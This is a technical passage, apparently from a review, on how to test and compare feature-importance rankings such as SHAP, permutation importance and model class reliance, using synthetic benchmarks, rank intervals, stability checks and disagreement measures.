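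An analyst can't reliably rank $x_3$ and $x_5$ from a small dataset. Suppose the outcome also contains noise with the same variance as the formula, about 23.8, and the analyst computes retraining importance on 512 test rows. Even with perfect models, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 0.9, more than six times the true gap, so the analyst would put $x_3$ above $x_5$ only about 56% of the time. A fair test should count the pair as a tie or score errors by their size.

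### When the coefficients are the answer

Transparent models avoid the blame problem but still need a definition of importance. In OpenXAI, the answer for a logistic regression is its list of coefficients, which is the same for every row. Agarwal and colleagues compared explanations with these coefficients on HELOC, a table of 9,871 credit records with 23 features. The scores below are the share of feature pairs that each method put in the same order as the coefficients:

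| Method | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.923 |
| SHAP | 0.603 |
| Gradient times feature value | 0.599 |
| Random scores | 0.500 |

SHAP scores barely better than guessing, mainly because the test treats the model's coefficients as the right answer. In a logistic regression, the gradient is the coefficients multiplied by a constant, so it gets a perfect score by definition. SHAP also accounts for how far the applicant's value is from the average. If two standardised features have coefficients of 2 and 1, and an applicant's values are 0.1 and 2, the contributions to the model's score before its conversion to a probability are 0.2 and 2, so the feature with the smaller coefficient contributes ten times as much.

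Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value gives almost the same result as SHAP, which supports this explanation. Integrated Gradients normally includes a similar multiplication, so its perfect score suggests that the benchmark used a version without it. SHAP also did worse on PGI, the benchmark's measure based on added noise. But adding equal noise to the features of a linear model also favours the ones with the largest weights, so this result isn't independent confirmation.

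Other researchers define the right answer differently. For a logistic regression, Akhavan Rahnama prefers the weight times the feature's value, $w_jx_j$, which varies between rows. *AGOP-IxG* explains a neural network trained on data from a linear formula, and takes the right answer from that formula. It uses the absolute value of the formula's weight times the feature's distance from its average, $|w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)|$, scaled so that the scores add up to 1. Suppose a linear model gives age a weight of 0.1 and the average age in the table is 40. The importance of age for a 40-year-old is then 0.1 by the coefficient, 4 by the product and 0 by the distance from the average, and all three numbers describe the model correctly.

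Some of this disagreement averages out in a global ranking. When features are standardised, mean absolute SHAP ranks a linear model's features by the size of their coefficients, or close to it if the features' distributions have different shapes. Unlike the coefficients, mean absolute SHAP doesn't depend on the features' units.

The right answer that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues obtain by experiment also depends on a definition of importance. Changing an input by one small step measures the local slope, which favours gradient methods over methods that compare a row with an average one. For the Friedman function, averaging the absolute sizes of the resulting output changes would produce the four-way tie. They report significant limitations in the nine explanation methods they tested across images, time series and tables, but some of the mismatch may arise because some methods measure something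 different.

### Exact Shapley values on synthetic tables

In a synthetic table, unlike in real data, the exact distribution of every feature given the others is also known. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) uses this in XAI-Bench, a library of generators with adjustable correlations and several kinds of outcome formula. Because the distribution is known, XAI-Bench can compute conditional Shapley values for a trained model without a sampler, and then correlate each method's scores with them.

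They tested a neural network on data from a nonlinear formula with a correlation of 0.5 between features, and a decision tree on a simulated version of a wine-quality dataset. The last column scores the same wine explanations by retraining, as in ROAR, and higher is better throughout:

| Method | Shapley correlation, network | Shapley correlation, wine | Retraining score, wine |
|---|---|---|---|
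| SHAPR (conditional SHAP) | 0.930 | 0.945 | 0.549 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.825 | 0.780 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.745 | 0.738 |
| MAPLE (local linear models) | 0.530 | 0.685 | 0.818 |
| Random scores | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.698 |

SHAPR ranks first on the Shapley measure, as expected, because the correct answer uses the same conditional replacement that SHAPR tries to estimate. On the wine data, however, SHAPR does worse than random scores on the retraining measure, where MAPLE ranks first. A high Shapley correlation shows that a method estimates its intended quantity well, but it doesn't show whether that quantity is useful.

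Agarwal and colleagues criticise XAI-Bench because models trained on its data may not follow the formula that generates the outcome. This criticism doesn't apply to the Shapley measure, which calculates the right answer from the trained model and uses the data generator only for the distribution of the features. It would be fair for a test that compared explanations directly with the formula.

### Averaging the models or the explanations

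When a test compares importance scores with the formula that generated the data, better models should improve the results. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* tests two ways of using several models. An analyst can average their predictions and explain the combined model, or explain each model and average the importance scores.

Suppose one model is $2x_1 + x_2 + 1.5x_3$ and another is $2x_1 + x_2 - 1.5x_3$, while the outcome is still $2x_1 + x_2$. As before, each model has a retraining score of −2.25 for $x_3$, so the average score is also −2.25. But averaging the predictions cancels the false terms, so the combined model has no error and $x_3$ gets the correct score of 0. SAGE gives the same numbers. Permutation importance is 0 for $x_3$ in both models and in the combined model, so averaging the predictions doesn't improve it.

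The paper derives a general formula for retraining importance under squared error. If $B$ models have predictions with a correlation of $\rho$, then, apart from sampling error,

$$\text{error of the combined model's score} = \Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\Big) \times \text{error of the averaged scores}$$

With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55, which would cut the squared error by about 70%. The proof leaves out any difference in bias between models trained with and without the feature, so the actual reduction can be smaller.

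The experiments used Friedman 1 and two other formulas. One of them, the Ishigami function, is

$$y = \sin(x_1) + 7\sin^2(x_2) + 0.1x_3^4\sin(x_1)$$

with inputs between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. If the inputs are independent, $x_3$ says nothing about the average outcome by itself and matters only together with $x_1$. The third formula, the G-function, multiplies one factor per input, so every input interacts with the others. The inputs of these two formulas had a correlation of 0.3. Each table had 20 features and as much noise as signal, and the researchers repeated the tests with 100 random seeds.

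With 512 rows and a neural network, explaining the combined model gave more accurate retraining scores on all three formulas and separated relevant from irrelevant features better. SAGE scores also improved. On Friedman 1, averaging the scores sometimes reduced their random variation more, but left a large systematic error. Permutation importance scores hardly improved, as the theory predicts, even though the combined model predicted much better than the individual ones.

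The advantage also appeared with 100 features, of which 25 mattered, and with TabICL, a tabular foundation model. Combining ten TabICL models substantially reduced the error in the retraining scores, but it made little difference to finding the relevant features because both approaches already did this almost perfectly.

The "true" scores in these experiments are estimates from 100,000 rows, so the experiments measure only how well a small sample reproduces the result from a large one. A method that measured the wrong quantity would do so in both samples and still pass. For Friedman 1, the researchers could have checked the retraining scores against the exact values of 8.33, 6.49, 2.22 and 2.08.

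### Finding the relevant columns

Many analysts only need to know which features are most important. Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, tested whether global scores select the right ones. They used SAGE and *Shapley effects*. Shapley effects divide the variance of a model's predictions among its features. In the three-feature example, they are the squared weights 4, 1 and 2.25, so they rank the features in the same order as mean absolute SHAP.

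The researchers trained logistic regression and XGBoost on four synthetic tables with known relevant features. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from each table, meaning random samples of rows with replacement, and selected the top $k$ features each time, where $k$ was the true number of relevant ones. They also measured how consistent the selections were, on a scale where 1 means that every sample gave the same set. The tables differ in the number of rows in the smaller class per feature:

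| Model | Rows in smaller class per feature | SAGE | Shapley effects | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5 | 0.74 | 0.81 | greedy search 0.88, best subset 0.77 |
| Logistic regression | 18 | 0.82 | 0.85 | greedy search 0.67, best subset 0.94 |
| XGBoost | 100 | 0.74 | 0.73 | mean absolute SHAP 0.73 |
| XGBoost | 200 | 0.81 | 0.83 | mean absolute SHAP 0.69 |

With 5 rows per feature, greedy search was the most consistent method, but no method reliably found the right set. Accurate predictions did not guarantee the right set either. XGBoost separated the two classes perfectly on both of its tables, yet with 100 rows per feature the three methods almost never selected all six relevant features. With 200 rows per feature, SAGE and Shapley effects usually did, but mean absolute SHAP rarely did.

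Shapley effects succeeded and SHAP failed, although both ignore the true labels. Describing the model's mistakes as well as its successes is therefore not enough to explain SHAP's failure. Shapley effects may have succeeded because they build on squared changes in the predictions, which give more weight to features with large effects in a few rows. Suppose one feature moves 2% of predictions by 1 and another moves every prediction by 0.03. The second feature has the larger average absolute change (0.03 against 0.02), but the first has the larger average squared change (0.02 against 0.0009).

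Wallsberger and colleagues conclude that the global scores are valid and reliable when the model has enough data. The XGBoost results support this better than the logistic regression results, because the two logistic regression tables also differed in their number of features (53 and 14). There are about 2.9 million ways to choose five features from 53, but only 2,002 from 14, so the task with 14 features was much easier in any case. An analyst with real data would also have to decide how many features to select.

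### From synthetic tables to real ones

The conditions that make the right answer certain also tend to make a test easy. OpenXAI's guarantee holds only when features are independent within each cluster, but many of the problems with shuffling and SHAP come from correlated features. Liu and colleagues found that most methods agreed less well with the model's behaviour as correlations rose. On one linear dataset, LIME's score fell by as much as 90% when the features were almost perfectly correlated. A good result on independent features is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a table where income, education and occupation are correlated.

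Tests on transparent models have a similar limitation, as Akhavan Rahnama points out, because a method that explains a logistic regression accurately may still fail on a black-box model. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is a reason for caution, since SHAP scores reveal local behaviour in linear models but not, in general, in neural networks.

A compromise is to make the synthetic data resemble a real table. For their wine data, Liu and colleagues measured the correlations between the 11 chemical features, drew new rows from a normal distribution with the same correlations, and gave each row a quality score based on the most similar real wines. They compared the real and simulated distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The average difference was 0.20 for the features and 0.23 for the quality scores, which they call a good fit. However, they compared the features one at a time, and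 a normal distribution can't reproduce skewed columns or nonlinear relationships. They acknowledge that synthetic data almost certainly differs from real data.

*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* reports a test closer to real data that used the activity of 50 genes in 572 breast-cancer patients. Earlier research had linked ten of the genes to the cancer subtypes that the models had to predict. The researchers shuffled the other 40 across patients, which made them irrelevant. Explaining a combination of ten models recovered the ten known genes faster than averaging ten explanations did, for both neural networks and logistic regression. But the shuffling also removed any correlation between the 40 genes and the ten, so the test had none of the irrelevant but correlated genes that make real gene data difficult.

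The same paper includes an application where the correct ranking is unknown, which predicts body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants of the UK Biobank health study. The combined model explained 62% of the variance, compared with an average of 54% for its ten members. Its ranking gave more weight to two proteins that earlier studies link to insulin and fat mass. This makes the ranking plausible, but biologists could probably have found a reason for many other proteins to rank near the top.

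Analysts can follow Liu and colleagues' advice and build a synthetic copy of a particular dataset, then vary its correlations to see when a method starts to fail. Failure on the copy is a good reason to distrust the method on the original, as long as the known answer uses the definition of importance that the analyst cares about. Success is weaker evidence that the method works on the original, which may contain relationships that the copy lacks.

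## Whether rankings repeat and whether methods agree

An analyst with real data and no known answer can still repeat the calculation and see whether the order changes. *Stability* is the degree to which a ranking stays the same when the sample, the training run or the random seed changes. Rankings can change for several reasons, and each needs its own check:

| What changes | What stays the same | How to check it |
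|---|---|---|
| The rows used to compute the scores | The model and the method | Rank intervals and significance tests |
| The training run | The method and the type of model | Training again with new seeds or new samples |
| The choice among equally accurate models | The method and the data | Model class reliance |
| The importance method | The model and the rows | Measures of agreement |

A ranking can pass one of these checks and fail another. With 100,000 rows, the scores for one neural network may be almost exact, but retraining the network with a different seed may still change the order of the features.

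### Intervals for ranks

Neuhof and Benjamini (2024), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, show that a ranking can depend on which rows are used to compute it. They trained a single XGBoost model to predict bike rentals from seven features, then ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP on 1,000 separate samples of 50 rows. The working-day column ranked fourth and the month fifth in 69.4% of the samples, and the two swapped places in 29.1%. An analyst who drew only one sample would see a complete ranking, with no sign that these two places were uncertain.

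Their method gives each feature an interval of possible ranks:

1. Compute every feature's score separately for each row. For mean absolute SHAP, these are the absolute SHAP values, and their average is the global score.
2. For each pair of features, subtract one feature's score from the other's in every row. A paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error to test whether one feature is more important than the other.
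3. Raise the p-values to allow for the number of tests. Seven features need 42 one-sided tests. Holm's procedure multiplies the smallest p-value by 42, the next by 41 and so on, and never lets an adjusted value fall below the one before it.
4. For each feature $j$, count the features that are significantly more important, $a_j$, and those that are significantly less important, $b_j$.

With $d$ features and rank 1 as the most important, the interval for feature $j$ is

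$$[\,1 + a_j,\; d - b_j\,]$$

The third step matters because 42 tests at the 10% level would produce about four false differences, on average, if all seven features were equally important. After the adjustment, the intervals are *simultaneous*, meaning that all of them together contain the true ranks with a probability of at least 90%. The "true" rank here is the one that the same model and method would give with unlimited rows. These are the results for one sample of 50 rows:

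| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 129.0 | 1 |
| Year | 44.8 | 2 |
| Temperature | 33.8 | 3 to 4 |
| Working day | 29.0 | 3 to 5 |
| Month | 24.0 | 4 to 5 |
| Weather | 10.9 | 6 |
| Day | 5.7 | 7 |

An analyst who wants the top three features should report four, because the rank intervals for hour, year, temperature and working day all include a rank of third or better.

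In most of Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, the intervals covered all the true ranks almost 100% of the time, so they were wider than necessary. They failed when the scores had very long tails, with small values in most rows and very large ones in a few. In one simulation with 30 features, the intervals covered all the true ranks in only 8% of samples of 100 rows and 1% of samples of 3,000. With a different correction for multiple tests, coverage was higher but still fell from 63% to 14%. Real tables can have such tails, as in the earlier example of capital gains. Neuhof and Benjamini recommend a test less sensitive to extreme values, but like Lee and colleagues' median test, it may miss a feature that matters in only a few rows.

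Shuffling adds another source of randomness to permutation importance. In the same researchers' simulations, the spread of the scores shrank as the number of rows grew but hardly changed with the number of shuffles. An error bar based on repeated shuffles of the same rows therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty.

### Testing only the top places

A reader who needs only the top few features doesn't need a comparison of every pair. Goldwasser and Hooker start with the highest-scoring feature and test whether it is really more important than all the others, allowing for the fact that the analyst picked it because it scored highest. If it passes, they test the next feature against those below it, and they stop at the first failure. When the runner-up is the closest competitor, the test comes down to computing

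$$z = \frac{\hat\phi_1 - \hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}$$

where $\hat\phi_1$ and $\hat\phi_2$ are the two scores and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ their standard errors. At an error rate of 5%, $z$ has to exceed 1.96. Suppose three features score 10, 8 and 7.5, each with a standard error of 0.5. The gap between the top two gives $z = 2.83$, which confirms first place. The next gap gives 0.71, so the order of the other two remains open.

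On a dataset of German credit applicants, this procedure tended to confirm more places in the ranking than Neuhof and Benjamini's, because it doesn't correct for every possible pair. But it assumes that the scores are independent, which is doubtful for global scores computed on the same rows. If two features tend to matter in different rows, the gap between their scores varies more than the formula allows, and the test may confirm an order too easily. The paired t-test avoids this problem by using the differences between the two features' scores directly.

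Goldwasser and Hooker's experiments used SHAP and LIME scores for single predictions, where the randomness comes from the method's own sampling. The SHAP tests of finished scores stayed within their error limits in all 60 settings, but at the 5% level they could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the credit applicants. The case for using the procedure on global scores is theoretical.

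More sampling can separate close scores, but the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. If two features' scores each have a standard deviation of 10 and their averages differ by 2, the formula above requires about 192 samples per feature. A gap of 1 requires about 768. Adding samples and retesting until the test passes raises the chance of a false positive. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two algorithms that account for this, one of which discards the samples behind an undecided pair and draws new ones.

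### Coefficients that repeat

The table that Kim and colleagues propose as a supplement to SHAP rankings includes a different kind of repetition. After choosing the top features by SHAP and fitting a linear model to the predictions, they resample the rows with replacement and fit the linear model again. If $\hat\beta$ is the original list of coefficients and $\hat\beta^{(b)}$ the list from resample $b$, the relative change is

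$$D^{(b)} = \frac{\lVert \hat\beta^{(b)} - \hat\beta \rVert}{\lVert \hat\beta \rVert}$$

The stability score is the average of $1/(1 + D^{(b)})$. If two coefficients move from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.4, for example, the change is 0.21 and the score is 0.83. Three of their seven datasets show that stability and a good fit are separate properties:

| Data | Share of the variation in predictions that the linear fit reproduces | Stability of the coefficients |
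|---|---|---|
| Power-plant output | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Bike rentals | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Californian house prices | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The coefficients of the linear fit to the bike-rental model's predictions barely change between resamples, but the fit leaves 60% of the variation in those predictions unexplained. The stability score alone therefore doesn't show whether the coefficients describe the model well.

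The table also gives a confidence interval and a p-value for each coefficient. Kim and colleagues warn that these don't account for the earlier selection of features by SHAP. Each p-value tests whether a coefficient is zero, which concerns its direction, so it can't show that a feature is ranked correctly. The resampling doesn't repeat the SHAP ranking, so an analyst still needs rank intervals to know whether the order would change.

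### New training runs

Neuhof and Benjamini's intervals can also cover variation in training if each trained model is treated as one observation. They trained random forests on different samples of 3,000 rows from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records from Florida, and computed permutation importance for each forest on the same 600 rows. All the forests were about 88% accurate. With ten forests, the intervals still left part of the feature ranking uncertain.

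These intervals describe the average score over many models, so they can be narrow even when individual models disagree. Suppose 60% of trained models score income one point above debt, and the other 40% score debt one point above income. Income's average score is then 0.2 points higher, and with enough models each interval shrinks to a single rank. The next model would still have a 40% chance of ranking debt above income. Anyone deploying a single model should therefore also report how often the order changes between models.

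Neural networks can give different rankings on the same training data because training starts from random parameters. Uçar and Hajiramezanali (2022), in *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking*, propose XTab to reduce this variation. It trains several copies of a small network that assigns a weight to each feature, averages the copies' parameters, and ranks the features by the weights the averaged network assigns.

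They tested XTab on a synthetic table with ten features. The label depends on $x_6$ in 45% of the rows, on $x_1$ in 35% and on $x_2$ in 20%, so the expected order is $x_6, x_1, x_2$. They ran XTab and four other neural-network methods ten times each with different seeds. The counts below, taken from their list of rankings, consider only the top three places:

| Method | Runs with the expected order | Runs with the method's own most common order |
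|---|---|---|
| XTab | 10 | 10 |
| Saliency maps | 5 | 5 |
| TabNet | 4 | 4 |
| INVASE | 3 | 7 |
| L2X | 0 | 8 |

TabNet, a neural network that selects features as it makes predictions, got the order wrong in six of ten runs. In three of those runs it put an irrelevant feature in third place, although its accuracy was always above 99%. L2X, which also learns to select features, never got the order right, but its rankings were more stable than TabNet's, and it gave the order $x_1, x_2, x_6$ eight times.

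The comparison favours XTab, because each XTab ranking combines several networks, while each of the other rankings comes from one. Averaging each feature's rank over ten runs would also give the expected order for TabNet, but not for INVASE or L2X. Combining models also reduced error in the earlier tests on synthetic tables, but it can't remove a mistake that appears in nearly every run.

The reported accuracies also don't fit the paper's description of the data. The label is supposed to be partly random in the 20% of rows that depend on $x_2$, which would limit any model to about 94% accuracy. The actual labels were probably less random than described. That wouldn't change the expected order of the features, which is based on the share of rows that depend on each one.

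### Equally accurate models

Repeated training finds only the models that one training procedure tends to produce. In the earlier example, two columns are identical and the outcome is their sum, so every model of the form $wx_1 + (2 - w)x_2$ predicts it perfectly. Ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, gives the columns equal weights in every run, so they always tie in the ranking. Yet the model $2x_1$ also predicts the outcome perfectly, and it ignores $x_2$.

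Fisher and colleagues' *model class reliance* measures how much such models can differ. The analyst chooses a class of models, a reference model $f_0$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The good models $\mathcal{G}_\varepsilon$ are those in the class whose risk is at most $R(f_0) + \varepsilon$. For feature $j$, model class reliance is the range

$$\Big[\min_{f \in \mathcal{G}_\varepsilon} \text{MR}_j(f),\; \max_{f \in \mathcal{G}_\varepsilon} \text{MR}_j(f)\Big]$$

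where $\text{MR}_j(f)$ is one model's reliance on the feature, measured by switching its values between rows. In the example with identical columns, the rise in error from shuffling $x_1$ is $2w^2$. If the weights can't be negative, $w$ lies between 0 and 2, and the range for each column is 0 to 8. If negative weights are allowed, the range has no upper limit, because $11x_1 - 9x_2$ is also a perfect model. The result therefore depends heavily on which models the analyst admits.

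Columns don't have to be identical for this to matter. Let the outcome be $x_1 + x_2$, where both features are standard normal, and consider only the models $(1 + t)x_1 + (1 - t)x_2$. With a tolerance of 0.05 in squared error, the permutation importance of $x_1$ has these limits:

| Correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Lowest importance of $x_1$ | Highest importance of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 2.32 |
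| 0.9 | 0.55 | 4.35 |

At a correlation of 0.9, $x_1$ is about eight times as important as $x_2$ in one good model, and the reverse is true in another. A larger class of linear models could widen these ranges but not narrow them.

If the lower limit of the range is well above zero, every good model in the class relies on the feature, which a ranking from a single model can't show. If the upper limit is close to zero, none of the good models relies on it much. The range doesn't show what a bank's current model does, so an auditor still has to test that model. It can be difficult to compute, because the analyst has to search for the accurate models that rely on the feature most and least. The search is much easier for linear models than for forests or neural networks.

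Kim and colleagues cite this work and a later study by Laberge and colleagues (2023) as evidence that equally accurate models can support different explanations. Laberge and colleagues rank one feature above another only when all the good models agree on the order, and otherwise leave the pair unordered. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, they would not rank $x_1$ against $x_2$. That seems a better summary than an average that happens to favour one of them.

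### Measuring disagreement between methods

Different methods can rank features differently even for the same model and the same rows. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies in the United States. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable. They looked instead at the top features, their order and their signs, and at how particular features compared, such as salary and credit score.

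Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one explanation of a loan refusal ranks debt, income, age and region in that order, and another ranks income, debt, region and age. Both agree on the sign of every feature. Four of the measures use the top $k$ features, here with $k = 3$, and the last two use a set of features that the analyst chooses, here all four:

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
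|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features that appear in both lists | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | Shared top features in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Shared top features with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Shared top features with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders | 0.60 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 0.67 |

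The same two explanations can agree fairly well by one measure and not at all by another. Measures that compare signs don't apply to mean absolute SHAP, because taking absolute values removes the signs. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) compares its global rankings with SHAP's on five tabular datasets, using rank correlation over all the features. This is a reasonable summary of overall agreement, but swapping the bottom two features lowers the correlation as much as swapping the top two.

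Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on four real datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, across types of model and data. In a separate online study, they showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. The experiments and the interviews concern explanations of single predictions, so these figures don't measure how often global rankings conflict. Averaging over rows could remove some of the disagreement, especially where it comes from sampling noise.

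### When SHAP and permutation importance conflict

In *A Model Explanation Framework Aligning Shapley Contributions and Permutation Feature Importance*, Wang, Mao and colleagues at Amazon trained an ensemble of decision trees to predict which of 1,470 employees would leave their jobs. They ranked its 52 input columns by permutation importance and by two settings of SHAP for trees. The *tree-path* setting estimates the effect of a missing feature from the number of training rows in each branch. The *interventional* setting uses marginal replacement, with values from a set of background rows. The rankings disagreed about satisfaction with the working environment, which came second by permutation importance, third by interventional SHAP and 27th by tree-path SHAP.

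The overlap between their published top-ten lists is small:

| Pair of rankings | Features in both top tens |
|---|---|
| Permutation and interventional SHAP | 4 |
| Permutation and tree-path SHAP | 3 |
| Interventional SHAP and tree-path SHAP | 2 |

Two lists of ten features drawn at random from 52 columns would share 1.9 on average, so the two versions of SHAP agree about as much as random lists would. No feature has the same position in any two of the lists. The term "SHAP ranking" therefore doesn't describe a method sufficiently, even for a single type of model.

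Wang and colleagues treat the permutation ranking as the ground truth and recommend the SHAP setting that agrees with it better. But permutation importance measures the loss of accuracy, so agreement with it can't show which setting describes the model's predictions better. The permutation ranking may also be unreliable. It puts the employee number tenth and comes from a test set of about 294 people, where one extra mistake changes the accuracy by a third of a percentage point.

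They attribute the low tree-path rank of environment satisfaction to its correlation with three job roles that ranked near the top. But the correlations they report between those roles and low satisfaction are all below 0.014, practically zero. Their data confirm that the settings give conflicting rankings but do not explain the conflict.

They also recommend increasing the number of rows until the overlap between SHAP's top 20 features and permutation's stops changing. In their data, the overlap was 70% with 50 rows and 75% from 100 rows onwards. The rankings can still change when the overlap is constant, since features can change order while the same number stays in both lists. Rank intervals would be a more direct check of whether the rankings are stable.

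Other comparisons show more agreement. *TraceSQL* (2026) ranks the features of a tree-based model that judges whether a database query answers a user's question. Five features ranked near the top by permutation importance, SHAP and the model's built-in importance. A sixth, whether the query uses a command that removes duplicate rows, ranked first by permutation importance, fourth by SHAP and lower still by the built-in measure. From these results, an analyst could safely report a group of leading features, but not which one is most important.

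### Agreement can be mistaken

Two methods that share a weakness can agree on a misleading ranking. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical columns, the outcome is $0.5x_3$, and the model is $x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3$. The shared column and $x_3$ are independent and standard normal. As in the earlier model $x_1 - x_2$, the first two terms cancel on every real row, so the prediction depends only on $x_3$. For $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the permutation scores are 2, 2 and 0.5, and the mean absolute SHAP scores under marginal replacement are 0.80, 0.80 and 0.40. Both methods put $x_3$ last because both break the link between the identical columns. More rows would narrow the intervals but leave the order wrong for someone who wants to know what drives the predictions on ordinary rows.

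Developers can also train a model so that explanations of it agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to adjust how much explanation methods disagree about a model as it is trained. This could help a company give its customers consistent explanations, but it doesn't show which explanation of the original model was right, because the training produces a different model.

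*A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026), which deals with databases of linked tables, notes that testing each method separately does not show whether the methods agree. It also cites earlier work on tabular models that found no principled basis for preferring one ranking over another. That conclusion is too pessimistic when the methods measure different things, as SHAP and permutation importance do in the three-feature model, because an analyst can then choose the method that measures what they need to know.

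Disagreement does indicate an error when two methods are meant to estimate the same quantity. If KernelSHAP and an exact Shapley calculation use the same model, rows and replacement values but give different rankings, KernelSHAP has probably drawn too few samples, or one of the programs has a bug. When the methods measure different quantities, disagreement can point to a problem in the model. If a feature ranks high by SHAP but scores near zero by permutation importance, as $x_3$ does in that model, the analyst should check whether the model has learned something false about it.
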